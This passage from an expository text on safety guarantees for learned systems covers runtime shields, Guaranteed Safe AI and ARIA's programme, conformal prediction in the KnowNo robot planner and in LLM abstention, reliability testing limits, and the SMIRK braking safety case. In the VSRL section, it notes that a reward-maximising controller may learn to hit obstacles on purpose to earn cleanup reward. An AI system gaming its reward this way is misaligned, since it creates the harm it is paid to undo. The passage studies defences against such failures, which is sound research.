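where *v* is the speed, *T* the longest time until the next decision, *B* the braking deceleration, *d* the measured distance to the obstacle and ε the detector's largest possible error. The first two terms give the distance covered before the next decision, and the third gives the braking distance after it. As an invented case, take a speed of 10 m/s, half a second between decisions, braking at 5 m/s² and a detector that is accurate to 1 m. Accelerating at 2 m/s² then requires a measured distance of more than 18.35 m, coasting more than 16 m, and braking more than 11 m. At 17 m the guard allows the vehicle to coast but not to accelerate.

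During training, the guard checks every action the controller attempts and replaces any unsafe one with a safe action chosen at random. Hunt and colleagues prefer this to a fixed substitute because the unpredictable result will probably teach the controller to avoid unsafe actions. They also prove that a learning method that would find the best policy without the guard will find the best safe policy with it.

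The experiments used four simple simulated tasks to compare PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with VSRL, which used PPO with the guard added. The figures are medians over at least four runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect some objects and avoid others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car at a set distance | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
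| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up a cluttered area | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, hitting an obstacle creates new mess, and the controller earns a reward for clearing it up. A controller that only maximises reward may therefore learn to hit obstacles on purpose. The guard prevents this without changing the reward, which is useful because designers often find it hard to express every safety concern as a penalty of the right size.

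### The proof assumes correct detection

The safety theorem has four assumptions. The detector must locate every relevant object to within ε, the system must start in a safe state and always have a safe action available, the model of motion must include everything that can happen, and the model of the controller must include everything the controller can do. Hunt and colleagues call these "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". The first assumption is hard to accept as mild or reasonable, because it is the same kind of claim as the altitude network's 10 m bound, which nobody knows how to prove.

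Suppose the vehicle above measures 17 m to an obstacle that is actually 14 m away. The guard allows it to coast for half a second, which leaves 9 m. Stopping takes 10 m, so even full braking ends in a collision at about 3 m/s. The rule and its proof are still correct. The theorem's conclusion is that the positions the detector reports are always safe, and only the first assumption connects those to the true positions.

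A missed object is worse than a misplaced one, because the guard cannot apply a rule to an object that isn't on the detector's list, and the detector lists an object only if its confidence is at least 50%. The experiments provide little evidence about this danger, because their pictures are simple, objects have a constant size, and the team trained the detector on copies of the same objects pasted onto the background. The zeros in the table show that the guard works when detection is nearly perfect.

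An earlier method by Fulton and Platzer, for systems that know their exact state, monitored both the controller's actions and whether the system's actual motion matched the model. Hunt and colleagues note that VSRL monitors only the controller's actions. VSRL therefore cannot detect when its model of motion is wrong. Restoring the motion monitor would help with wrong equations of motion, but it could still miss a constant error in measured position, because the reported movements would look normal.

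### Shields under uncertain perception

A shield can allow for uncertain perception by permitting only actions that are safe in every state the system might be in. Suppose the gauge in the small tank may be wrong by up to 1. If it reads 3 while the valve is closed and free to move, the true level is between 2 and 4, and the valve can safely open or stay closed. If the gauge may be wrong by up to 2, the same reading means the level is between 1 and 5. The valve must open at 1 and stay closed at 5, so neither action is safe in every possible state.

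*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) warns that even with perfect perception, shields can lead to what it calls stuck states, in which the shield permits no action. (The tank's shield avoids them because its game covers every future step.) The paper's shield does not need a precise model of how perception fails. It aims for what the paper calls local safety, which means that after each permitted action there is very likely a continuation that stays safe, with a stated probability, for a limited number of steps. This is weaker than the tank's guarantee. The controller may not know which continuation is safe, since it cannot observe its true state.

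Earlier readings can sometimes help a stuck shield find a safe action. If the gauge with an error of up to 2 read 5 one step earlier, the level was then between 3 and 7. With the valve closed, the level has since fallen by 1, so it is now between 2 and 6. The current reading of 3 means it is also between 1 and 5. The level must therefore be between 2 and 5, and keeping the valve closed is safe at any level in that range.

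*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses past observations in a similar way, but with probabilities. It assumes that engineers know how the system moves and have a limited set of labelled examples of its perception system's outputs. From these examples, it calculates a range for each error rate instead of a single figure. For example, TaxiNet's success rate on 7,035 pictures of an aircraft pointing straight was 67.5%, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 69%. With only 100 pictures and the same success rate, the interval would be about 58% to 77%, and a shield would have to allow for the whole range.

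At each step, the shield computes a cautious set of beliefs about where the system might be and blocks actions that don't meet a chosen minimum probability of safety. The guarantee is that the calculated ranges contain the true error rates with high probability and that, if they do, every permitted action meets this minimum over a fixed number of steps. In four case studies, the method and its variants were safer than existing alternatives.

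This improves on assuming that the detector is right, because engineers can estimate error rates from data. But the ranges hold only for conditions like those in the data, so distribution shift can invalidate them. Persistent errors, like those that skid marks cause in TaxiNet, are also a problem unless the model's state includes their cause.

A safety guarantee over a limited number of steps can also weaken quickly in long use. Suppose a shield guarantees a 99.9% chance of safety in every two-second period, whatever happened before. An hour contains 1,800 such periods, so the shield guarantees only about a 17% chance (0.999^1800) of a safe hour, though the true chance may be much higher.

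### Guaranteed Safe AI

The tank's shield uses a model of the environment, a specification and a program that solves the game. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes the same parts for whole AI systems, including very capable ones. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

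Dalrymple (2024) argues for the proposal in *Safeguarded AI* by pointing to the limits of testing. An evaluation can reveal problems, but it covers a finite set of questions, so passing it gives little confidence about the rest. Users can also combine AI models with other software in far more ways than testers can try. Dalrymple would prefer a bound on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible starting condition.

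*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe above certain thresholds of risk or capability. Its reason is that society already demands high safety standards of critical infrastructure, and some AI systems may soon be at least as critical.

Dalrymple also explains that such proofs might become practical because AI could build the models and find the proofs. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because a small program can check a proof even if finding it took enormous effort. Similarly, finding the tank's 51 winning states takes several passes, but anyone can check the finished list in one pass by confirming that each state has an action that keeps the tank in a listed state.

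His example of a specification for a physical system compares two futures, one in which the AI controls the system and one in which it does nothing. The probability that the AI's control harms somebody who would otherwise have been unharmed must be below 1 in 10,000. This is at least precise enough to debate, but as written it treats harm to one person the same as harm to a thousand, and it does not penalise an AI that fails to prevent an accident. Designers could change both, but each change requires a decision about which risks people should accept, which cannot be made by mathematics.

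### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main objection is that no adequate model of the physical world exists, so a proof about a model is weak evidence of what will happen. Dalrymple considers one version of it, that nobody can write a formal definition of real-world safety. Ariane 5 and the Cruise collision lend some support to the main objection, because proofs that assumed Ariane 4's velocities, or that nobody could be under the car, would have missed those accidents.

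Dalrymple replies that the model needs to cover only the parts of the world that matter for a given task, such as balancing an electricity grid. AI systems would help experts build it from scientific papers and data, and teams of people would audit every change. The model would allow for uncertainty about what will happen by using probabilities where experts can estimate them and a range of possibilities where they can't. The safety bound would have to hold for every possibility in that range.

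The last reply is the strongest, because a model with wide ranges can be right without being precise. The tank's shield works for any inflow up to 2 litres per second, and nobody has to know the actual figure. But wider ranges can leave a shield with no safe action. The tank's shield always had one when the gauge error was at most 1, but not when it could be as large as 2. For a complicated system, a model broad enough to include everything that might happen could rule out every useful action. Wide ranges also don't help with a factor that nobody thought to include. Auditors might find some of these omissions, but they are likely to miss many of the same factors the modellers missed.

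The objection is therefore more damaging for some applications than for others. Power engineers already use detailed mathematical models of grids. For an AI assistant that talks to millions of people, the guarantee would require a model of how its words affect them, and nobody has one that could support a bound of 1 in 10,000. A supporter can reply that if nobody can model a system's effects, nobody should be highly confident that it is safe, and its developer should not deploy it. That is a coherent position on the burden of proof, but a supporter who takes it is no longer claiming that the guarantee is achievable.

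### What the ARIA programme became

Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* set out a research programme to test these claims in practice at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme had three planned parts: building tools for models and proofs, training AI controllers that could be verified, and using those controllers in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

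In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second part. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would therefore probably arrive anyway. ARIA put the £18 million set aside for that work into the tools instead. It later made cybersecurity the main focus of the applications and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems.

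Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, rewrote the programme's thesis in May 2026. A second reason for the change, she writes in *Safeguarded AI*, was that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with such proofs had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

According to the current web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, eight cybersecurity projects are sharing £22 million. Existing projects on physical systems continue to their planned end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

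Software is a sensible place to show that proofs can scale, because a program interacts mainly with other software and hardware, which engineers can describe far more exactly than a road or a hospital. Ammann mentions that formally verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that anyone can model the physical world well enough. The programme originally set out to test that, and the cancelled funding round was its clearest opportunity to do so.

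Ammann's thesis includes plans for cases where its mathematical model turns out to be wrong. A run-time monitor would check whether new observations fit the model and alert people to anomalies that might affect safety. For some physical systems, the design combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof about all three together.

The thesis does not specify what the backup should do once observations contradict the model. If the proof about the backup relies on that same model, the proof no longer holds when the backup is needed. The backup therefore needs its own proof with weaker assumptions. For a taxiing aircraft, the brakes can be the backup, because they don't depend on TaxiNet's estimates. An electricity grid is harder, since switching it off is one of the failures the controller is meant to prevent.

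## Statistical guarantees: a robot planner that asks for help

A shield's reliability depends on how accurate its model of the environment is. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that needs no such model, only a set of examples with known right answers. It can turn any predictive model's confidence scores into sets of predictions that contain the right answer with at least a chosen probability, which is called a coverage guarantee.

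Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to build KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model that always acts on its favourite option may choose the metal one. This would be a silent error, so KnowNo creates a signal in four steps:

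1. The language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The program asks the model which option is correct and reads off the probability the model gives to each letter. (The probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, so letters are easier to compare.)
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
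4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose engineers have collected *n* = 99 situations and labelled the correct option in each. They want the set to contain the correct option at least 90% of the time, so the permitted miss rate ε is 0.1. Split conformal prediction, the usual form of the method, works as follows:

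1. For each of the 99 situations, calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". Here the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold *q* is the 90th smallest score.
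4. In a new situation, keep every option for which 1 minus its probability is at most *q*.

The word "split" refers to keeping these calibration examples separate from the data used to train the model.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new situations is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. Without ties, the new situation's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th when added to the 99 old scores. The set contains the correct option exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest old score. This happens when the new score is among the 90 smallest of all 100, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability.

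This argument holds however good or bad the model is. A poor model gives the correct options low probabilities, which raises *q* and makes the sets larger. But the number of examples matters. With only eight, the formula gives rank 9, which doesn't exist, so the program would have to keep every option.

Now take the request about the bowl, and suppose *q* is 0.75. The program keeps options with a probability of at least 0.25. The probabilities here are invented:

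| Option | Probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| A: put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.52 | yes |
| B: put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.31 | yes |
| C: put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.09 | no |
| D: open the microwave and wait | 0.05 | no |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.03 | no |

Two options remain, so the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", option A might have had a probability of 0.93, and the robot would have acted without asking.

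If the person always answers correctly, the plan can fail only when the set lacks the correct option. The robot then either carries out the only option in the set, which is wrong, or asks the person, who sees no correct option and halts the robot. Ren and colleagues count both as failures, although halting is usually much less harmful.

### What happened in the experiments

Most of the experiments used PaLM-2L, a long-outdated Google language model, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls in response to instructions with unusual names ("receptacle" for a bowl), vague numbers ("a few blocks") or vague positions ("next to the green bowl"). In 200 trials of each method on each kind of ambiguity, KnowNo's success rate stayed closest overall to the 85% target.

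The team then tested two real robots. One sorted toy food in several steps according to a simulated person's preferences. The other picked up and put away objects in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a chosen level. They tuned Simple Set to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo, so that the main difference would be how often each asked for help.

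| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of requests |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of requests |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | never |

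Asking clearly helped, and KnowNo asked less often than Simple Set for the same number of correct plans. But in the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks, well below the 85% target. The guarantee covers the plan, not its execution, so the robot can still drop the bowl when the plan is right. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the robot can carry out its actions and that the text given to the language model fully describes the objects. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the planner may treat an ambiguous request as unambiguous.

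The food-sorting result is close to its target, but with 50 trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 87%. The support for the guarantee therefore comes from the proof, and the trials mainly show that the proof's assumptions were not badly wrong in this setting.

### An average over situations

Coverage of 90% is an average over all the situations the robot might meet. Suppose 80% of requests are easy and 20% are hard, and the set contains the correct option for 99% of the easy requests and 54% of the hard ones. The average is 90%, so the guarantee holds, but the robot fails nearly half the time for someone who mostly makes hard requests.

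The guarantee is also an average over the sets of calibration examples that engineers might have collected. With a sample of 99, the threshold can come out too low or too high, and there is about a 6% chance that the true coverage is below 85%. KnowNo therefore uses 400 examples and a stricter threshold. To have 99% confidence that coverage is at least 85%, it must calibrate at about 89%. Labelling 400 examples took the team about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

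Coverage also doesn't limit the error rate when the robot acts alone. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone on 33% of requests, and 13% of all plans were wrong. At worst, if it had carried out all the wrong plans without asking, 39% of its unaided actions would have been wrong. The true figure is probably lower, since the robot acts alone when the model scores one option far above the others, but the guarantee doesn't rule out 39%.

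The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, so even a model with no useful knowledge of the task could meet the target by asking almost every time. Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. 87% of its plans were still correct, but it asked for help with 86% of requests.

Asking for help can cause delays, as when Waymo cars stalled after too many asked at once. Frequent questions may also make people careless. The guarantee assumes that people never choose wrongly. If a person chose wrongly in 5% of the kitchen robot's questions, the failure rate could rise by up to 3.4 percentage points.

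### Twenty steps at 90%

The more steps a task has, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If each of 20 steps independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For a 90% chance of success overall, each step would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time. The steps of a real task are rarely independent, because one action changes what the robot sees next, and ordinary conformal prediction doesn't account for this.

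KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. Engineers record sequences of situations in which the robot takes the correct action each time. Each sequence's score comes from its worst step, the one where the model gave the correct action the lowest probability. With 99 sequences and a 90% target, the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. If the worst step of a new task is within the threshold, every other step is too, so the program can apply the threshold one step at a time and the guarantee still covers the whole task.

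The drawback is a more cautious threshold, since one difficult step is enough to give a sequence a high score. The food-sorting robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials, even with a target of only 75%.

### Language models that decline to answer

A language model that answers questions may have nobody to ask for help, but it can abstain from answering. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to this case by choosing a threshold that limits an average loss, such as the share of wrong answers that reach the user.

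Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that abstention has an unavoidable minimum. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of all questions, and the user accepts an error rate of at most α among the answers given. If the model answers a share *p* of the questions, errors among those make up at most αp of the total. The model can be wrong on at most all of the rest, so

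μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

and the share of abstentions, 1 − p, must be at least (μ − α)/(1 − α). One large model had an average error of 24% when picking out names in text. To reach 10%, it would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs, even if its confidence scores ranked every answer perfectly. On a set of factual questions where models had an average error of 80%, the minimum is 78%.

This check is useful because it needs only an error rate, which a team can measure before building anything. In practice, confidence scores are imperfect, so the system has to abstain more often than the check suggests. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, the best of three statistical tests could certify only 80 of them.

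*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) applies risk control to mathematical problems under a limit on how much text the model may generate. Their method measures how improbable each piece of the answer was when the model generated it, averages this over the most improbable 10% of pieces, and withholds the answer if the average is too high. Chen and Li set the cut-off using labelled problems and a rule much like KnowNo's. With 99 problems and a permitted rate of 10%, at most nine wrong answers may pass. The method needs only one attempt at each problem, whereas many others compare several.

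On a hard set of problems, calibration reduced wrong submissions from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, including those the model left unanswered, against a target of 6.5%. The model submitted correct answers to only 16.6% of problems, so about a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong. Kotte's target applies to submitted answers, which is the guarantee a user needs if they see only those answers. A claim of "6% risk" over all problems could easily mislead that user.

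Stricter limits also leave users with fewer answers. In *IntroConformal* (2026), models that describe pictures abstained more as the risk target became stricter, though the measured risk stayed below the target throughout.

### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails when new situations differ systematically from the calibration examples. If a robot calibrated on requests from one household moves to another where people phrase things differently, the 90th smallest score from the first household no longer provides a guarantee in the second.

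Kotte measured the effect by calibrating on one dataset and testing on another, in cases where the model's error rate was above the target. The error rate exceeded its limit in 14 of 16 such transfers. Continually adjusting the threshold as results came in did no better at any of the seven adjustment speeds tested, although it worked well when conditions changed gradually. A separate monitor correctly certified none of the 16. But it needs the right answer for every case, including those where the model abstained, which few real deployments could supply.

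Robust conformal prediction allows in advance for limited distribution shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies it to monitors that predict whether a system will break a temporal-logic rule. For the taxiing aircraft, the rule might be to stay within 8 m of the centreline. Suppose a monitor predicts that the aircraft will stay at least 3 m inside that limit. Each score is how far a past prediction overestimated the true margin. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 1.2 m, the true margin is at least 1.8 m with 90% probability, provided the distribution has not shifted.

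The robust version of the monitor uses a higher-ranked score. Suppose the engineers assume that the new conditions change the probability of any event by at most five percentage points. They then calibrate for 95% instead of 90%, so they use the 95th smallest score. If that score is 1.9 m, the guaranteed margin shrinks to 1.1 m. In the 2025 experiments, only the robust version achieved the target of 80% coverage.

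But someone has to supply the five percentage points, because the calibration examples contain no information about conditions that nobody has sampled. Engineers who collect enough data in the new conditions to measure the shift could often recalibrate on that data instead. The method is most useful when they can bound the difference but not remove it, for example between a simulator and a well-studied vehicle. If the shift could be as large as ten percentage points, a 90% target would require the example ranked 100th, which doesn't exist in a set of 99. The monitor could then guarantee no margin and would have to raise an alarm every time.

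### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

A target of 85% or 90% suits a robot that tidies a kitchen. The example specification in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. We can calculate how much testing would support a claim at that level.

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, we need enough trials that a system with that failure rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

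(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *n* of roughly 3/*p*. For *p* = 1/10,000, the exact requirement is 29,956 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

Conformal prediction can't avoid this data requirement. With ε = 1/10,000, the rank formula needs at least 9,999 calibration examples. To have 95% confidence in the coverage for one particular calibration set, engineers need 29,956 examples, the same number as before. With either minimum, the threshold is the highest score in the set, which comes from the most confusing situation, so the robot would probably ask about nearly everything.

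Tests of neural networks can sometimes produce this many trials with little effort. To test local robustness, a program can generate thousands of slightly altered pictures and compare each label with the original one, so nobody has to supply the right answer. NNV, one of the tools in the 2025 VNN-COMP verification contest, includes a method of this kind. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for networks that label every pixel. The method draws random inputs from the permitted region, runs the network on them, and uses conformal prediction to calculate a set that contains the network's outputs with a stated probability.

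Statistical guarantees are attractive because they scale to large networks. A network that labels street scenes can have 256 × 512 × 19 outputs, or about 2.5 million, and VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of NNV's documentation, calls exact methods impractical at that size. The statistical method only has to run the network, so the network's internal structure hardly matters.

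A statistical guarantee is weaker than a proof about every input because it applies only to inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution. For example, a guarantee that fewer than 1 in 10,000 altered pictures receive the wrong label still holds if one in a million does. It doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the mislabeled pictures instead of drawing at random.

The difference may explain NNV's refuted proofs in the 2025 contest, where Kaulen and colleagues moved the tool from fifth to sixth after allowing for rounding. If those proofs came from the conformal method, its guarantee may still have been correct, because it permits rare exceptions. The error would be reporting a probabilistic result as "proved". A separate verdict for statistical results that includes the probability and the distribution would let users distinguish them from proofs.

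### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft and nuclear plants need far lower failure rates. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made the classic argument that testing cannot establish such figures. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces the wait to 114 years, but they point out that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

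They also considered ways to shorten the testing. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. But the later bugs are so rare that finding the last one needed would still take tens or hundreds of thousands of years in their examples. Another is to test faster than real time. This can work for a system that receives one input a day, but it is harder for a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more a second. Testers must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking is even harder for a learned component, because the correct output may depend on human judgement.

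Later writers and standards broadly agree. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

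Combining several protections could get around the problem if they failed independently. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 requests, and a separate monitor misses one in 100 such mistakes. A few hundred trials are enough to support each of these figures, and multiplying them gives one missed mistake in 10,000 requests. But the multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently, and Ariane 5's two computers did not. Butler and Finelli reject the assumption of independence even for software written separately by different teams, because experiments with such programs cast doubt on it and testing it at very low failure rates would take as long as testing the whole system.

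## A structured safety argument: the SMIRK emergency brake

Proofs, monitors and test results each support part of the claim that a system is safe. An assurance case, also called a safety case, brings such evidence together in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Few complete examples for learned components are public. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system they built as a demonstration.

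SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one and the detection passes two further checks, the car brakes as hard as it can. One check compares the image with the training data, and the other applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground. The driver remains in charge of everything else.

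The safety case covers a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. Even for this simple setting, it draws on 34 documents, data sets and other pieces of evidence.

### Claims, strategies and evidence

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents a safety case as a diagram. A goal is a claim, such as "the network meets its safety requirements". A strategy explains how smaller goals together support a larger one, and a solution points to evidence, such as a test report. The diagram also shows the context in which a claim applies, the assumptions behind it and the justification for each strategy.

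SMIRK's diagrams follow a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in six stages, each ending with a GSN pattern for engineers to fill in.

1. **Scope:** decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. **Requirements:** translate these into requirements that engineers can measure on the network.
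3. **Data:** specify the data and collect separate sets for training, internal tests and final verification.
4. **Learning:** train the network and test it internally.
5. **Verification:** test it on data that played no part in its development, or prove properties of it.
6. **Deployment:** install it in the system and show that the system stays safe in use, including when the network makes mistakes.

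AMLAS assumes that the system's own safety requirements are correct. Engineers have to justify them in a separate safety case for the whole vehicle.

### From the top claim to a test result

The part of SMIRK's argument that concerns missed pedestrians runs as follows, in slightly shortened form:

1. The top goal is that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements in the stated driving conditions.
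2. The strategy is to deal separately with two hazards: missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking", which means braking for something else.
3. For the first hazard, the goal is that the component identifies pedestrians in all valid scenarios when a collision is less than four seconds away.
4. The numerical requirement is that the component misses pedestrians within 50 m in at most 7% of images.
5. The evidence is a test on 92,592 images, in which the component missed a pedestrian 2,927 times, or 3.2%.

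Other goals support the test itself. For example, the engineers who led the verification did not help develop the network, and the test used three pedestrian figures that were not in the development data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker.

The weakest step in the argument is from "all valid scenarios" to 7%. The camera supplies ten images a second, so a pedestrian missed in one image may be detected in the next, but this helps only if the misses are scattered. A further requirement is therefore that the component miss a pedestrian at most once in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images. The results table applies a looser limit of 97%, so SMIRK's score of 97.7% passed the test in the table but failed the requirement as written. If the misses had been independent, the score would have been about 99.6%, so they tend to cluster, as TaxiNet's errors did near skid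 marks.

The numerical limits also have a weak basis. Under AMLAS, the criteria for acceptable risk should be explicit, but SMIRK's requirement of 93% accuracy within 80 m comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues then checked that SMIRK could meet this requirement, which doesn't show that meeting it is safe enough.

Borg and colleagues relied on tests because they considered formal methods too immature for a network as complex as YOLOv5. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, add that perception has no complete formal specification. They also recommend analysing the ordinary code around the network. In an earlier version of YOLO, they found memory-handling faults that could cause it to load incorrect but plausible parameters. That would be a silent error in conventional software, and existing tools can look for it. However, few such tools exist for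 Python, the language SMIRK is written in.

### What SMIRK does with an unfamiliar image

The sixth stage of AMLAS deals directly with error handling. Engineers must predict the component's mistakes and record them in an "erroneous behaviour log". They must then show that the system monitors for these mistakes and responds acceptably. To do this, SMIRK relies mainly on out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs that differ from the training data.

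SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it approximately. The compressed version has 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of the picture's original size, so the network can't simply copy the picture. The network learns to rebuild pictures like those in its training set, and it should make larger errors on any others.

The program squares the error at each pixel and averages the results. Suppose three pixels have brightness values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the rebuilt values are 0.22, 0.45 and 0.81. The squared errors are 0.0004, 0.0025 and 0.0001. Their average is 0.001, which is below SMIRK's threshold of 0.004, so SMIRK would accept the picture. If the rebuilt values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the average would be about 0.0067 and SMIRK would reject it.

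The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or fog, but the background outweighed the difference between a pedestrian and a cone. The final version uses only the part of the image around the detected object. It doesn't check objects closer than 10 m, because at that range the autoencoder could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders.

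If the autoencoder rejects an image, SMIRK does not brake. It keeps rejecting the object in it for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show. The reasoning is that a driver can brake for a pedestrian SMIRK has missed but can do almost nothing about sudden unwanted braking.

This is more reasonable than Uber's reliance on its operator, because SMIRK's driver is driving the car. At 70 km/h, an object four seconds away is 78 m ahead, and an attentive driver can stop in that distance. But emergency brakes exist largely for drivers who haven't noticed the danger, and SMIRK has no display or alarm to warn them that it has rejected a possible pedestrian. A warning would be a sensible compromise, since a false alarm is much less dangerous than false braking.

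### The construction worker

The autoencoder had a large effect on the verification results:

| Objects within 80 m | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 330 | 23 |
| Images with a missed pedestrian | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

A false positive is a detection that overlaps a real pedestrian too little or not at all. The network alone exceeded its required limit of false positives in 0.1% of images, and adding the autoencoder reduced the rate to 0.015%. But the autoencoder caused nine more missed detections for each false positive it removed. All the additional misses were within 50 m of the car.

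Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. His miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the businesswoman's barely changed. This increase matters because road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in a road. The training pedestrians were two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The autoencoder correctly flagged the construction worker as different from them, so the system did not brake for him, even though the network had correctly detected a pedestrian.

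SMIRK's log of erroneous behaviour lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's problems at close range, but not the construction worker. Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements. The omission is more serious because a rejected object stays rejected, so a single rejection before braking begins can prevent SMIRK from braking for that person. AMLAS suggests nearly the opposite approach to brief gaps in detection. Because people don't vanish, a system can ignore a few missed frames after it has seen someone.

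Tests of the complete system went better. SMIRK braked immediately in all 25 basic pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. SMIRK never braked for an object in the 13 scenarios without a pedestrian, but those objects were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator offers little variety in non-pedestrian objects. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how SMIRK would respond to a deer or a roadside statue.

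### A monitor with a guarantee

The autoencoder has no guarantee about which images it will reject. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposed a monitor that makes a guarantee possible by recording activity inside the network itself.

After training, engineers run the training data through the network again and record which neurons in a chosen layer are on or off. With four neurons, the recorded patterns might be 1101, 1001 and 0110. In use, the monitor compares each new pattern with this list. The pattern 0011 differs from the nearest recorded ones in two places, so a monitor that tolerates one difference would raise a warning. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) reviews other versions, which record the range of values for each neuron instead.

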